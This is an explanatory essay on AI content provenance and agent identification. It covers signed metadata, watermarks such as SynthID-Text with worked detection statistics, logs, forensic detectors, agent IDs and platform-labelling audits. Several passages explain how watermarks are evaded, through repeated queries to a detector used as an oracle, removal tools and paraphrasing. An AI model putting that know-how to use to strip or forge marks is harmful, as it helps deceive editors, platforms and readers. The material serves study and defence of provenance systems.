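# What AI developers owe outsiders who need to recognise their systems' outputs and agents

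## What does it mean for an outsider to recognise an AI system's work?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and code. AI agents, which take actions over several steps, also browse websites, fill shopping baskets and run programs. The developer, meaning the organisation that builds the model or system, can often tell that a particular text or visit came from its system, or can design the system so that other people can tell. Without that help, most people have to guess because they lack provenance, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) defines as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. A recognisability duty is a developer's obligation to give people outside the organisation a way to tell that an output or action came from its system.

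An editor at a regional newspaper might receive an emailed 700-word eyewitness account of a factory fire from a sender who does not answer the phone. The prose is smooth and oddly general, so the editor suspects that a language model wrote it and would like to ask every developer of such a model whether its system did.

Suppose a small online shop's server recorded several thousand requests for price pages overnight, and in some of the visits the visitor put shoes in a basket and left without buying them. The owner suspects an AI agent and has a different question for the developers, which is whether the visitor is theirs.

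The editor has a text that will still be there next week and can be copied to anyone. Its wording may carry some trace of its origin, though people may have edited or translated it along the way. The shop, by contrast, is responding to a visit as it happens. It has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to serve the page, and it has little to go on except what the visitor chose to send.

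If the shop got a correct answer for every visit, the owner could count the visits but would still not know what they were for. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, mentions AI assistants, search indexing, content aggregation and automated testing among the uses of agents, and a shop might welcome some of these and turn others away. The owner would also need to know how much of an operator's traffic reaches the shop overall, and for what purposes. Only the operator sending the traffic can provide this information in full. Traffic disclosure is the publication of that information: the names of the operator's automated visitors, the network addresses they use, their purposes and volumes, and a contact for complaints.

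### The parties

European documents call the developer that puts a system on the market the "provider". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product. The agent operator is the party whose servers or software send an agent's requests. An outsider is anyone affected by an output or action who neither built nor deployed the system. The editor and the shop are outsiders, as are readers, fact-checkers and regulators.

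One company can hold several of these roles. If a customer asks a developer's own assistant to find running shoes, and the developer's servers fetch the shop's pages, the developer is also the agent operator. If a start-up rents access to the developer's model and runs a shopping agent on its own machines, the start-up is both deployer and agent operator, and the developer's computers never contact the shop. If the shop asks the developer whether the visitor is its own, the developer could truthfully say yes, because the agent uses its model, or no, because the start-up made the visit. This is why *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for identifiers that show whether and which agents are involved, would link an action to the user, the developer and the deployer rather than to a single name.

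When an agent runs on a model that a developer hosts, the knowledge needed to answer is also split between two parties, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes. The affected website's operator can see the agent's actions and network traffic. The company hosting the model can see the calls to the model and the customer account behind them, but not what the agent does elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the shop's case, a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service. That company has a full record of the traffic but no link to the account responsible, so it doesn't know whom to contact.

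### Four ways to trace an output

**Signed metadata** is a note that travels with a file, records how the file was made, and carries a cryptographic signature. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't be used to make signatures. In C2PA's scheme, Content Credentials, the software that makes or edits an image computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the image does. It writes the hash into the note along with facts such as the image's origin and later edits, then signs the note. Another program can recompute the hash and check the signature to detect any tampering.

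The note is easily lost, however. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) observe in *SynthID-Image* that people and platforms often strip metadata by accident and that stripping it on purpose is trivial. The editor's email had no place for such a note, because it was free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) use this term in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of European commitments, for a bare sequence of characters with no file format around it, such as the words in a chat window.

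**A watermark** is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a slight bias in word choice in text, a faint pattern over the pixels in images, and a subtle pattern in the sound wave in audio. The developer derives the pattern from a secret key, and a detector with that key tests whether the content fits the pattern better than chance would explain. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a statistical hypothesis test. The test assumes that the content is unrelated to the key, and the detector reports a watermark only if the fit would be unlikely under that assumption.

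A developer can safely publish the public key that others need to check its signatures. A watermark's key has to stay secret, because the same key is used to place the mark and to find it, and anyone who had it could forge the mark. To let the editor check for a watermark, the developer therefore normally has to run the check itself or build a tool that does.

**A log or a fingerprint** is a record the developer keeps of its system's outputs. Logging means storing outputs word for word and searching them later. Fingerprinting means storing a condensed description of each output, which still matches after some changes to the content. Neither method adds anything to the text or image. Keeping a record of what users produced raises privacy questions, and a search finds only what the developer kept.

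**Forensic detection** looks for traces that a system leaves unintentionally, such as habits of style in a text or regularities in the signal of an image. It usually relies on a classifier trained on examples of human and machine work. It is the only one of the four methods that needs nothing from the developer, so outsiders try it first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its success as limited, and Dao and colleagues add that such classifiers come with no guarantee on how often they mistake human work for machine work. Gowal and colleagues distinguish detecting AI-generated content from establishing where it came from, since even a perfect detector of machine-made images would typically not identify the particular source. The editor would learn that a machine wrote the account, but not which developer to ask about it.

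### Wrong answers and repeated questions

A detection service is a website, program or programming interface that reports whether submitted content carries a developer's mark. The service gives a false positive when it attributes content from elsewhere to the developer's system, and a false negative when it misses content that the system produced. The false positive rate is the share of content from elsewhere that the service wrongly flags, so a detector with a rate of 1 per cent will flag about 100 of every 10,000 letters by human writers. In the editor's case, a false positive harms a real witness, whose account goes unheard, while a false negative may lead the newspaper to print a fabricated one.

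If another developer's model wrote the account, "no mark found" is the correct answer to the editor's question, not a false negative. The editor would be wrong to conclude from it that a person wrote the account.

A detector's plain answer helps an attacker as well as the editor, because both learn whether the detector found the mark. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes how an adversary can make a small change to marked program code, submit it, check the answer, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark, all without learning the secret key. In principle, someone could also alter a human-written text until the detector does find a mark. The forged mark would falsely attribute the text to a developer whose system had no part in it.

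A detector is a verification oracle if an adversary can query it repeatedly to test whether a removal or forgery has worked. (Cryptographers use "oracle" for any system that answers questions without showing how it works.) Any detector that gives a yes or no answer can serve as one. The developer can limit who queries the detector and how often, but an answer that helps the editor can also help an adversary.

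### What a website learns from a visit

A visit to a website consists of requests. In each one, a program on the visitor's side sends the server a short message that names an action and a target, usually "get this page", along with header fields, which are lines of further information. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for the web's basic protocol, calls any program that starts a request a "user agent". The term is unrelated to AI and covers browsers, web-crawling robots, household appliances and light bulbs, whether or not a person is present. An AI agent visits the shop through a user agent, but a visit made without a person present may not involve AI.

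One of the header fields is the user-agent string, in which the program identifies itself. Mozilla's *User-Agent*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of a common command-line tool that sends "curl/7.64.1", its name and version. For historical reasons, almost all browsers' strings begin with "Mozilla/5.0", whoever made the browser. Chrome's also includes "like Gecko" and "Safari", which refer to other companies' software, so that websites will treat it as compatible. The standard discourages programs from passing themselves off as others, but the sender can put anything in the string. An agent may also have an innocent reason to look like a browser. Meunier and Major point out that it may be controlling an ordinary browser and need pages to display properly. The shop's log may then correctly record thousands of visits from Chrome without showing who was controlling the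 browser.

The shop also sees the network address, or IP address, that a request came from. This is harder to fake than a string but often points to the wrong party, because an agent operator may rent machines from a cloud company, which then owns the address. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an address may not identify a single running agent. A request can also include a header field called From, meant for the email address of the person who runs a robot, so that a website can complain. Under the standard, robots should fill in this field, but websites should not rely on it to decide whom to admit.

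### Label, mark, claim and proof

People often confuse four things here. A visible label is a notice for human readers, such as the words "AI-generated" under a photograph. A machine-readable mark is a signal for software, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that readers normally don't notice. Either can exist without the other, as when a magazine labels a picture that carries no mark. The developer's system adds the mark when it generates the content, while whoever publishes the content usually decides whether to label it.

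A claim of identity is a sender's statement about who it is, such as a user-agent string, that anyone else could have made. A proof of identity is something that only the holder of a particular key could have produced and that the recipient can check. An agent identification header, a field in a web request that states which operator sent it, can be either, depending on whether the operator signs the request. In Meunier and Major's scheme, the visitor sends the web address where its public keys are. They write that the address is "a claim rather than an identity" until the website has connected it with a key that verifies the request.

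The distinction applies to content as well. Signed metadata is both a mark and a proof. An unsigned note in the same file is also a mark, but it is only a claim, since anybody can type one. A visible label on its own is also only a claim. A watermark is harder to classify because it is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, but detection has an error rate and somebody may have forged the watermark.

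A valid signature on a web request proves only that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed it. According to Meunier and Major, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission to do what it is doing.

### What a known source leaves open

The same limit applies to content. C2PA says of its own standard that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true or accurate, and the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* likewise describes labels as telling people that content is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that machine-made text can be accurate and that much of it is partly human. They describe a newsroom that uses one AI tool to transcribe interviews, another to summarise background documents and a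 third to suggest headlines, after which editors choose, rewrite and check. A single label on the finished article would tell readers almost nothing about this process. They also worry that once marks become common, people may assume that everything unmarked is real.

The source still matters. An eyewitness account is worth printing because it comes from someone who saw the event, so if a model wrote the whole text, the editor has a good reason to find the witness before going further. But a real witness may have seen the fire and asked a model to tidy up the grammar. A mark in the text would look the same whether the model wrote the whole account or only tidied it.

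The shop is in a similar position. An agent with a valid signature may still be collecting prices for a competitor, and the anonymous visitor that left shoes in the basket may have been acting for a customer who meant to come back and pay.

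## Why should developers, and not outsiders, carry the duty?

The editor could look for the witness without help, and the shop could slow down every visitor that requests too many pages. Outsiders already do this kind of work, but it takes staff time and leads to dropped stories and lost customers. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, a 2023 paper by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, argues that developers should take on much of the burden. It proposes a law for any organisation that builds a foundation model (a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT) for public use. The organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for the model's output before release, and anyone could use the detector free of charge afterwards.

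The case rests on four claims:

- Outsiders need to know whether a model produced what they are looking at.
- They cannot find out reliably on their own.
- The developer can make it possible at modest cost.
- Outsiders will act on what they learn.

The authors wrote little about the last of these in 2023 and returned to it in a sequel a year later. By then they could credit their proposal with some influence on the EU's AI Act. Pedreschi later became vice-chair of Working Group 1, one of the two expert groups behind the EU's Code of Practice, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) lists that group's subject as marking and detection techniques.

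### Who needs to know

Knott and colleagues argue that people judge a text differently once they know how it was produced, though they do not claim that human work is better. A teacher wants to know whether a student has learned the material. A client wants to know how much checking went into a contractor's report, and a patient wants to know the same about a doctor's written advice. Knott and colleagues had earlier claimed a general right to know, but in this paper they prefer a comparison with food. People have no universal right to know what is in everything they eat, but for some products the need is strong enough to justify the expense of a label.

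Other laws, in force or in draft, did not help the editor. Some required chatbots to identify themselves to the people using them, but the editor never talked to the model. The draft AI Act required people who spread deepfakes to label them, which a sender who wants to deceive a newspaper will not do.

The food comparison, though, supports a narrower duty than the one proposed. Printing ingredients for every shopper harms nobody, but a detector open to everyone also helps people check that they have removed a mark. If the duty rests on the needs of teachers, editors and content moderators, a developer could meet it by giving those groups verified access.

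Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has started roughly this way. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among the bodies eligible to use its text detector, but the list does not include the patient with the doctor's letter.

### What outsiders can find out alone

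Generators learn from human work, so the differences that an outside classifier relies on should shrink as generators improve. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, add that a successful detector can speed this up. Once somebody finds a measurable difference between human and machine text, anyone training a new generator can penalise it for showing that difference until the difference disappears.

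Outside detectors have done better than this reasoning suggests. In the same 2024 paper, the authors call recent detectors for one family of image generators "impressively reliable" and see some promise in text detectors that need no training on labelled examples. They expect reliable outside detectors to appear from time to time without help from developers. Companies such as Pangram sell detection as a service. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions one of the writing habits these companies look for, frequent use of the word "quietly".

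Outsiders can sometimes recognise a system's output without the developer's help, but they cannot count on it. When a new model comes out, nobody outside the company knows how often an existing detector will miss its output until somebody has collected enough of that output to test the detector on. Text that a person and a model wrote together is also hard for an outside classifier to identify, as Knott and colleagues point out, whereas the developer can look up the prompts that led to it.

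Style detectors and watermark detectors also make different kinds of errors. A detector that looks for habits of style tends to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, because they happen to write that way. Knott and colleagues want somebody to check whether false positives fall more heavily on some demographic groups. A watermark detector can also wrongly flag a person's writing, but it does so when the words happen to fit a secret key, which has little to do with how that person usually writes.

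If only a signal built into the generator will last, only the model's developer can supply it. Knott and colleagues also give a practical reason for placing the duty on the company that trains the model rather than on the firms that build products with it. Most of these products run on a small number of models, and a detector for the underlying model still works on text from a product built on it. A regulator would therefore need to deal with a handful of companies rather than thousands. Anyone checking a text would still have several detectors to consult, so Knott and colleagues also want a tool that queries all the common ones and combines their answers. They leave open whether a company, a non-profit body, a regulator or the developers themselves should run it.

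### What it costs the developer

Marking text seems to place little burden on developers. Anthropic says its watermark only changes the source of the randomness Claude uses to choose between equally suitable words. The model produces no extra text, so it costs the same to run, and the company's internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Google DeepMind, which published the underlying method, used a watermarked model for part of the live traffic to its chatbot, Gemini, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between it and the unmarked model. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Both companies have products to sell, and their tests could have missed a small difference.

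Watermarking does little harm partly because it marks text less where a mark would do damage. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one next word is right, so there is no choice in which to hide a pattern. Factual passages and most program code therefore carry less of a mark than other text.

Running a detector for the public adds a further cost. Knott and colleagues suggest that advertising could pay for it, that small firms could build on open-source detectors, and that governments might fund the research. They also think that developers need detectors for their own purposes. A model retrained indiscriminately on machine-made text gets worse (an effect known as model collapse), so a developer wants to filter such text out of its training data. But this only gives the developer a reason to build a detector for itself, since it can filter its data without giving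 the editor access to the detector.

OpenAI seems to have been in this position for some time. According to Knott and colleagues, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built a detector for ChatGPT's text, had kept it for two years and was still debating whether to release it. The detector was reportedly "99.9% effective" on texts of sufficient length, but that figure does not distinguish between machine text it missed and human text it wrongly flagged. One sticking point was a survey in which nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it supported reliable detection and a rival did not.

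A survey of this kind measures what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do, and it doesn't establish their reasons. Some may have feared unfair suspicion over honest work. Others may have been handing in essays they had not written, and a law has no reason to protect the business they bring. The condition about the rival matters most for the argument, because OpenAI was worried about being the only company to mark its outputs. Knott and colleagues see the episode as a case for a general rule, since customers cannot switch to a competitor with unmarked outputs if every competitor marks them.

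The EU now has such a rule, and OpenAI has changed its practice there. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported that in October 2026 the company announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU, with an opt-in for API customers. But OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

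Knott and colleagues predicted a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply a European rule everywhere because it is simpler to run one system. Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region, but OpenAI has found one. The situation in the survey now exists outside the EU, where one large developer marks its text and a large rival does not have to. A rule that covers one market therefore removes the commercial objection only in that market.

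### Whether anyone acts on the answer

In their 2024 sequel, Knott and colleagues expect that schools and employers would use reliable detectors without being told to, if these existed, because both need to know who did the work. If a detector flagged a student's essay, the teacher could ask the student to explain it. Newspapers and broadcasters have reputations to protect, but many have been slow to adapt.

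Knott and colleagues worry most about social media companies. US law does not hold these companies responsible for what users post, and they have less reason than a newspaper to present themselves as trusted sources. The researchers would therefore require them to run detectors on everything posted, label the AI content found, and publish figures on how much there is. Accounts that post machine-made content in bulk for advertising money would drop in the rankings. Knott and colleagues would also ask search engines to flag or demote sites full of undeclared AI text.

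In 2025 Indicator, an online publication, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. Over three weeks it put up 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best on images, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only what people had made with TikTok's own tool.

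A second audit followed in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator found some progress:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | roughly 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. These are small samples posted by one publication, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the billions of images that ordinary users upload. The pattern of failures is more informative because it can be traced to particular causes. Meta's generator appeared to leave out Content Credentials, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition that promotes them. It did record the origin of its images in another metadata field. IPTC, the press industry body that defines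 that field, found that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and concluded that those three were not reading the field.

A duty on developers alone would not have fixed that. Readers may also misinterpret a label. The remaining problems Indicator lists include users who struggle to interpret AI labels and people who dismiss real images as synthetic.

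The claim that outsiders will act is the weakest of the four for people scrolling through a feed, because they depend on a platform to pass the mark on. It is much stronger for an editor who already suspects a particular text and has to make a decision by the evening. This favours a service that people can query over a mark that is useful only if a third company displays it. But the service has to work, and when Indicator tested developers' own detectors in August 2026, only one recognised all the images from its own company's generator.

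### The same argument for agents

The shop's problem leads to a similar argument. *Visibility into AI Agents* treats an agent identifier as a more general watermark that covers everything an agent does, including its requests to other companies' services. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what such an identifier might contain. It would refer to one "instance" of a system, roughly one user's session with it, much as a tail number refers to one aircraft and not to all Boeing 747s. The identifier would come with a description of the system and its test results, a record of incidents involving it, and links to any agent that started this one or was started by it.

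The shop would see the ID along with the request. Auditors and regulators could get it later from the shop or from records. The ID need not show the user's name to everyone, and one suggestion is that only government authorities might see the name.

In one of their scenarios, an agent that collects recommendations for its user malfunctions and begins to flood discussion forums and overload websites. Each site can block the agent, but it then moves on to the next. If the agent carries an ID, the sites can report the ID to the company that runs the agent. If the company reads its complaints, it can see that several concern the same ID and shut the agent down.

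In another scenario, an agent starts several others, through different companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. The phone service keeps each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably also trace them by asking internet providers about network addresses, but the IDs would save time.

The reasons for placing the duty on the company that runs the agent resemble those for detectors. That company, usually also the developer when these papers appeared, already sees the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can easily and routinely attach an identifier, such as a header field in a request. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that software, unlike a human representative, can automatically produce a detailed record of its own activities. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment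 Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support identifiers that show which developer is accountable.

Unlike a newspaper reader, a website has software that can act on an ID at once. It can slow down agents that arrive without one or refuse them a large purchase, which gives operators a reason to supply IDs even if no law requires them. Chan and colleagues compare this with the way browsers pushed websites towards encrypted connections by warning visitors about sites that lacked them. But as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes, an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first operator to adopt one gains very little. That is an argument for a common rule, much like the argument about OpenAI's rivals.

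Yet Chan and colleagues ask for much less than Knott and colleagues do. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they want services to keep admitting agents without an ID. They are cautious because an ID that follows an agent from site to site works like a tracking cookie, and a long-running personal assistant's ID would reveal a lot about its owner. Services might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some away. A watermark that contains no information about the user does not raise these worries, so the case for marking text only partly applies to agents.

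### Evaders, honest users and unmarked content

A common complaint about marks is that they identify only the outputs of people who don't try to remove them. InfoQ (2026) reports that programmers began releasing tools to remove watermarks from text within hours of the first ones appearing. Southern reports that OpenAI's own tests show editing can weaken its mark.

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 letters written by models that mark their output, 900 sent by honest people and 100 by a campaign posing as local residents. If the mark is lost from a tenth of the honest letters and nine tenths of the campaign's, the detector will flag 810 honest letters and 10 from the campaign. Only about 1 per cent of the flagged letters are deceptive, compared with half of the 180 unflagged ones, so an editor who treated the mark as a sign of bad faith would almost always be wrong.

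Knott and colleagues expected an arms race between detection and evasion, so their proposed law would require a detector that is reliable against the evasion methods known at the time. If a new tool defeated a developer's watermark, the developer would have to find something better. They suggest checking text against logs of past output, which seems to withstand paraphrasing better than watermarking does. Anthropic instead concedes that a complete rewrite removes its mark, but adds that the result is then arguably no longer AI-generated. That is a fair reply if a person does the rewriting, but a weak one if a second model does it in a few seconds. Someone who runs an openly downloadable model may never have had a mark to remove. The duty would still expose people who don't try to hide their use of AI, such as a student who pastes in a generated essay, so its value depends on how many deceivers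 make no effort to avoid detection.

The honest users in the example also have a grievance, because a watermark can label their own work as AI output. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release they had drafted themselves could end up with an AI signature if they used Claude to clean it up or translate it. The risk is small for light corrections. Only words the model chose carry the watermark, and Anthropic expects a few corrected commas and verbs to leave too little to detect. The risk is greater for translation, because the model chooses every word. If a scientist writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the whole English text will be watermarked even though every idea in it is hers.

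Knott and colleagues would let the developer leave out the mark when it judges from the prompts that a person had a sizeable role in the work. This would help the scientist, but it would also let anyone avoid the mark by pasting in a rough draft, perhaps from another model, and asking for a rewrite. It therefore seems better to keep the mark and explain to teachers and editors that it proves only that the system was involved, not that anyone did something wrong.

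Developers have tried to guard against the misplaced trust in unmarked content that worries Germani and Spitale. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that when the company's public checker finds no mark in an image, it reports no conclusion about the image's origin. But most people will never open the checker, and will see an unlabelled picture in a feed and form their own view of where it came from.

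Seals of approval can mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes the case of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. In a badly run scheme for certifying agents, the worst operators could likewise be the most eager to display the badge.

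Knott and colleagues propose that platforms display a general notice whenever their detection is down or impaired, so that users don't draw conclusions from a missing label. Instagram would have had to display this notice constantly in March 2026, when 90 of the 105 test images on the platform had no label.

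## How does a detection service work, and what does its answer prove?

A newspaper that receives a suspicious photograph can upload it to Google's SynthID Detector, a website that looks for an invisible watermark called SynthID. Google developed the watermark, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao also put it in media their systems generate. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, describes the two answers the site gives. "Watermark detected" means an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file, and "watermark not detected" means the site found no confident signal. For video and audio, the site also shows which segments carry the watermark.

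The service bases its answer on a numerical score that the newspaper never sees. How far the newspaper can rely on the answer depends on how the service calculates the score and on what share of the pictures people submit is marked.

### From upload to answer

A tool that checks signed metadata, such as Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker, looks for a Content Credential in the file and checks its hash and signature, without computing a score. It must also identify whose key made the signature, since anyone can create a key and sign with it. The Content Credentials standard therefore includes a list of trusted signers. It also includes a list of time-stamp authorities, organisations that certify when a signature was made (C2PA, 2025). The certified date lets the tool accept an old signature whose key has since expired.

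If everything matches, the user learns where the file came from and whether anyone has altered key information about it, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Unless a key is stolen or a program is faulty, this check should almost never name the wrong signer. But it works only if the note is still attached. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. None had any signed metadata left, because X removes it from every upload.

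An image watermark survives this kind of upload, but detecting it is probabilistic. In the system that Gowal and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, one neural network, the encoder, takes a finished picture and returns a copy with tiny changes. A second network, the decoder, takes a picture and produces a score. The engineers train the two together, penalising them when the decoder misses a marked picture or flags an unmarked one, and limit how much the encoder may alter the picture so that the mark stays invisible. Between the encoder and the decoder, they crop, compress or recolour the pictures so that the decoder learns to find marks after ordinary handling.

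After training, the engineers choose the score above which the service will report a mark. They run the decoder on unmarked pictures and set this threshold according to the false positive rate they will accept. A lower threshold would find more marks but produce more false alarms.

A developer searching a log would look for stored outputs that resemble the submitted text and report a match if one was close enough. Larger logs produce more false matches. If an unrelated text had a one-in-a-billion chance of resembling any given stored output, a search through a billion independent outputs would find at least one false match about 63 per cent of the time. To limit false matches as the log grew, the developer would have to require closer matches, and would then miss more texts that people had edited.

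### How SynthID-Text marks a text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini chatbot. Anthropic says Claude's text watermark is a version of it.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, it might draw "grey" or "overcast". SynthID-Text replaces this draw with a knockout tournament:

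1. The software combines the secret key with the four tokens just written and computes a number from them, called the seed.
2. From the seed it computes a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate token. The values look like coin flips to anyone without the key, but anyone who has the key can compute them again. Each round of the tournament has its own set of values.
3. It draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates.
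4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher value wins, and chance decides a tie. The winners meet in the next round, and the last one left becomes the next token of the text.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 tournament rounds. Playing out every round would take more than a billion candidates per token, so the software can instead calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly.

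The tournament favours "grey" over "overcast" only after certain sets of four tokens. A different set gives a different seed, which is as likely to favour one word as the other, so over all possible seeds each word keeps the probability the model gave it. This holds as long as each match has exactly two candidates. With three or more, the mark is stronger but the model's choice of words shifts. If the same four tokens recur within a response, the software skips the mark at that point, because repeating the same preference could push the model into loops.

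The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. For each token, it recomputes the seed from the previous four tokens and looks up the token's values under that seed. It then averages all the values. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, because its tokens were chosen without the key. Marked text should average higher, because tokens with a value of 1 won more of their matches.

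### A worked example with one round

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single-round tournament, which Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) also used for their simulations in *Watermarking*. If every word is one token, the software draws two candidate words, and *c* is the probability that they are the same.

If the draws are the same, there is no contest, and the word has a value of 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a value of 1 unless both candidates have 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance that the chosen word has a value of 1 is therefore

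0.5 × *c* + 0.75 × (1 − *c*) = 0.75 − 0.25*c*

Suppose the model is choosing between two words with probabilities of about 72 and 28 per cent. Then *c* is about 0.6, and the chosen word has a 60 per cent chance of having a value of 1, compared with 50 per cent for unmarked text.

The detector has to decide whether a surplus of ones is larger than luck would explain. For a text of *n* words, the usual measure is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would give on average:

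z = (number of ones − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

A marked text of 200 words will have about 120 ones, which gives z = 20/7.07 = 2.83. About 3 in 1,000 unmarked texts of that length have at least as many. A marked text of 50 words will have about 30 ones, also 60 per cent, but z is only 5/3.54 = 1.41, and about one in ten unmarked texts of that length has at least as many. A service that accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent requires a z-score of about 2.33, so it would flag the longer text but not the shorter one.

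These are averages, and individual texts vary. At that threshold, the detector would catch about 16 per cent of marked 50-word texts, about 69 per cent of marked 200-word texts and nearly all marked 800-word texts.

In factual text and program code, which leave the model less choice of words, the two draws coincide more often. The values of *c* in this table are only illustrations:

| Kind of text | *c* | Chance that a word has value 1 | Words needed for an average z of 2.83 |
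|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.6 | 60% | 200 |
| Factual passage | 0.8 | 55% | 800 |
| Program code | 0.95 | 51.25% | 12,800 |

Halving the surplus of ones means the detector needs four times as much text. Few of the programs people ask chatbots to write are close to 12,800 words long. Extra rounds help because each adds another value per word to the average, but each round also leaves less randomness in the model's choice of words, so later rounds help less.

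Ordinary editing weakens the mark by more than the share of words replaced, because each word's value depends on the word itself and the four before it. Replacing one word therefore spoils up to five values. If an editor replaces one word in ten at random, only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the values survive. The average z-score of the 200-word text then falls from 2.83 to 1.67, below the threshold. The detector can't identify the spoiled values, so it averages them with the intact ones. Delbianco and colleagues found that a developer who overlooked the effect of this averaging would claim about twice the true tolerance for edits. For texts of about 4,000 tokens in their simulation, the developer would promise detection with 36 per cent of the tokens replaced, when the real limit was 20 per cent.

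Mixing marked text with unmarked text has a similar effect. If a journalist pastes the marked 200 words into an article with 800 words of her own, the whole article will have about 520 ones in 1,000 words, and z drops to 1.26. A detector could score each passage separately and find the pasted one, but each additional passage it scores adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Accuracy in published tests

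Published results are far better for images than for text. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant of Google's image watermark that the company offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They altered the photographs in 30 ways, including cropping, compression, noise and colour filters, applying each change first at a random strength and then at the most severe setting.

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1 per cent of the unwatermarked answers.

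| Test | Content | Marked items detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Photographs, changes of random strength | 99.98% | 0.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Photographs, most severe changes | 99.72% | 0.1% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 1% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Prose, 400 tokens | 56–59% | 1% |

The image detector found nearly all the marked images, even though its false positive rate had to be one-tenth that of the text detector. Much of the gap is probably because images have more room for a mark. Each image in that test had 512 × 512 pixels, or about 262,000, and the encoder can slightly adjust any of them. A 200-token text offers at most 200 choices, and for many of these the model has only one option.

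Google ran the image test on its own product and published no comparable figures for the website. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* reports an outside test of a live service, OpenAI's checker, which found SynthID in 36 of 200 GPT-Image-2 pictures from X. That 18 per cent mainly reflects how many of the pictures OpenAI had marked. The first pictures with the mark dated from 25 April 2026, when OpenAI was still introducing it, and most of the others had never had one. The checker flagged none of 200 real photographs, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of photographs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 200.

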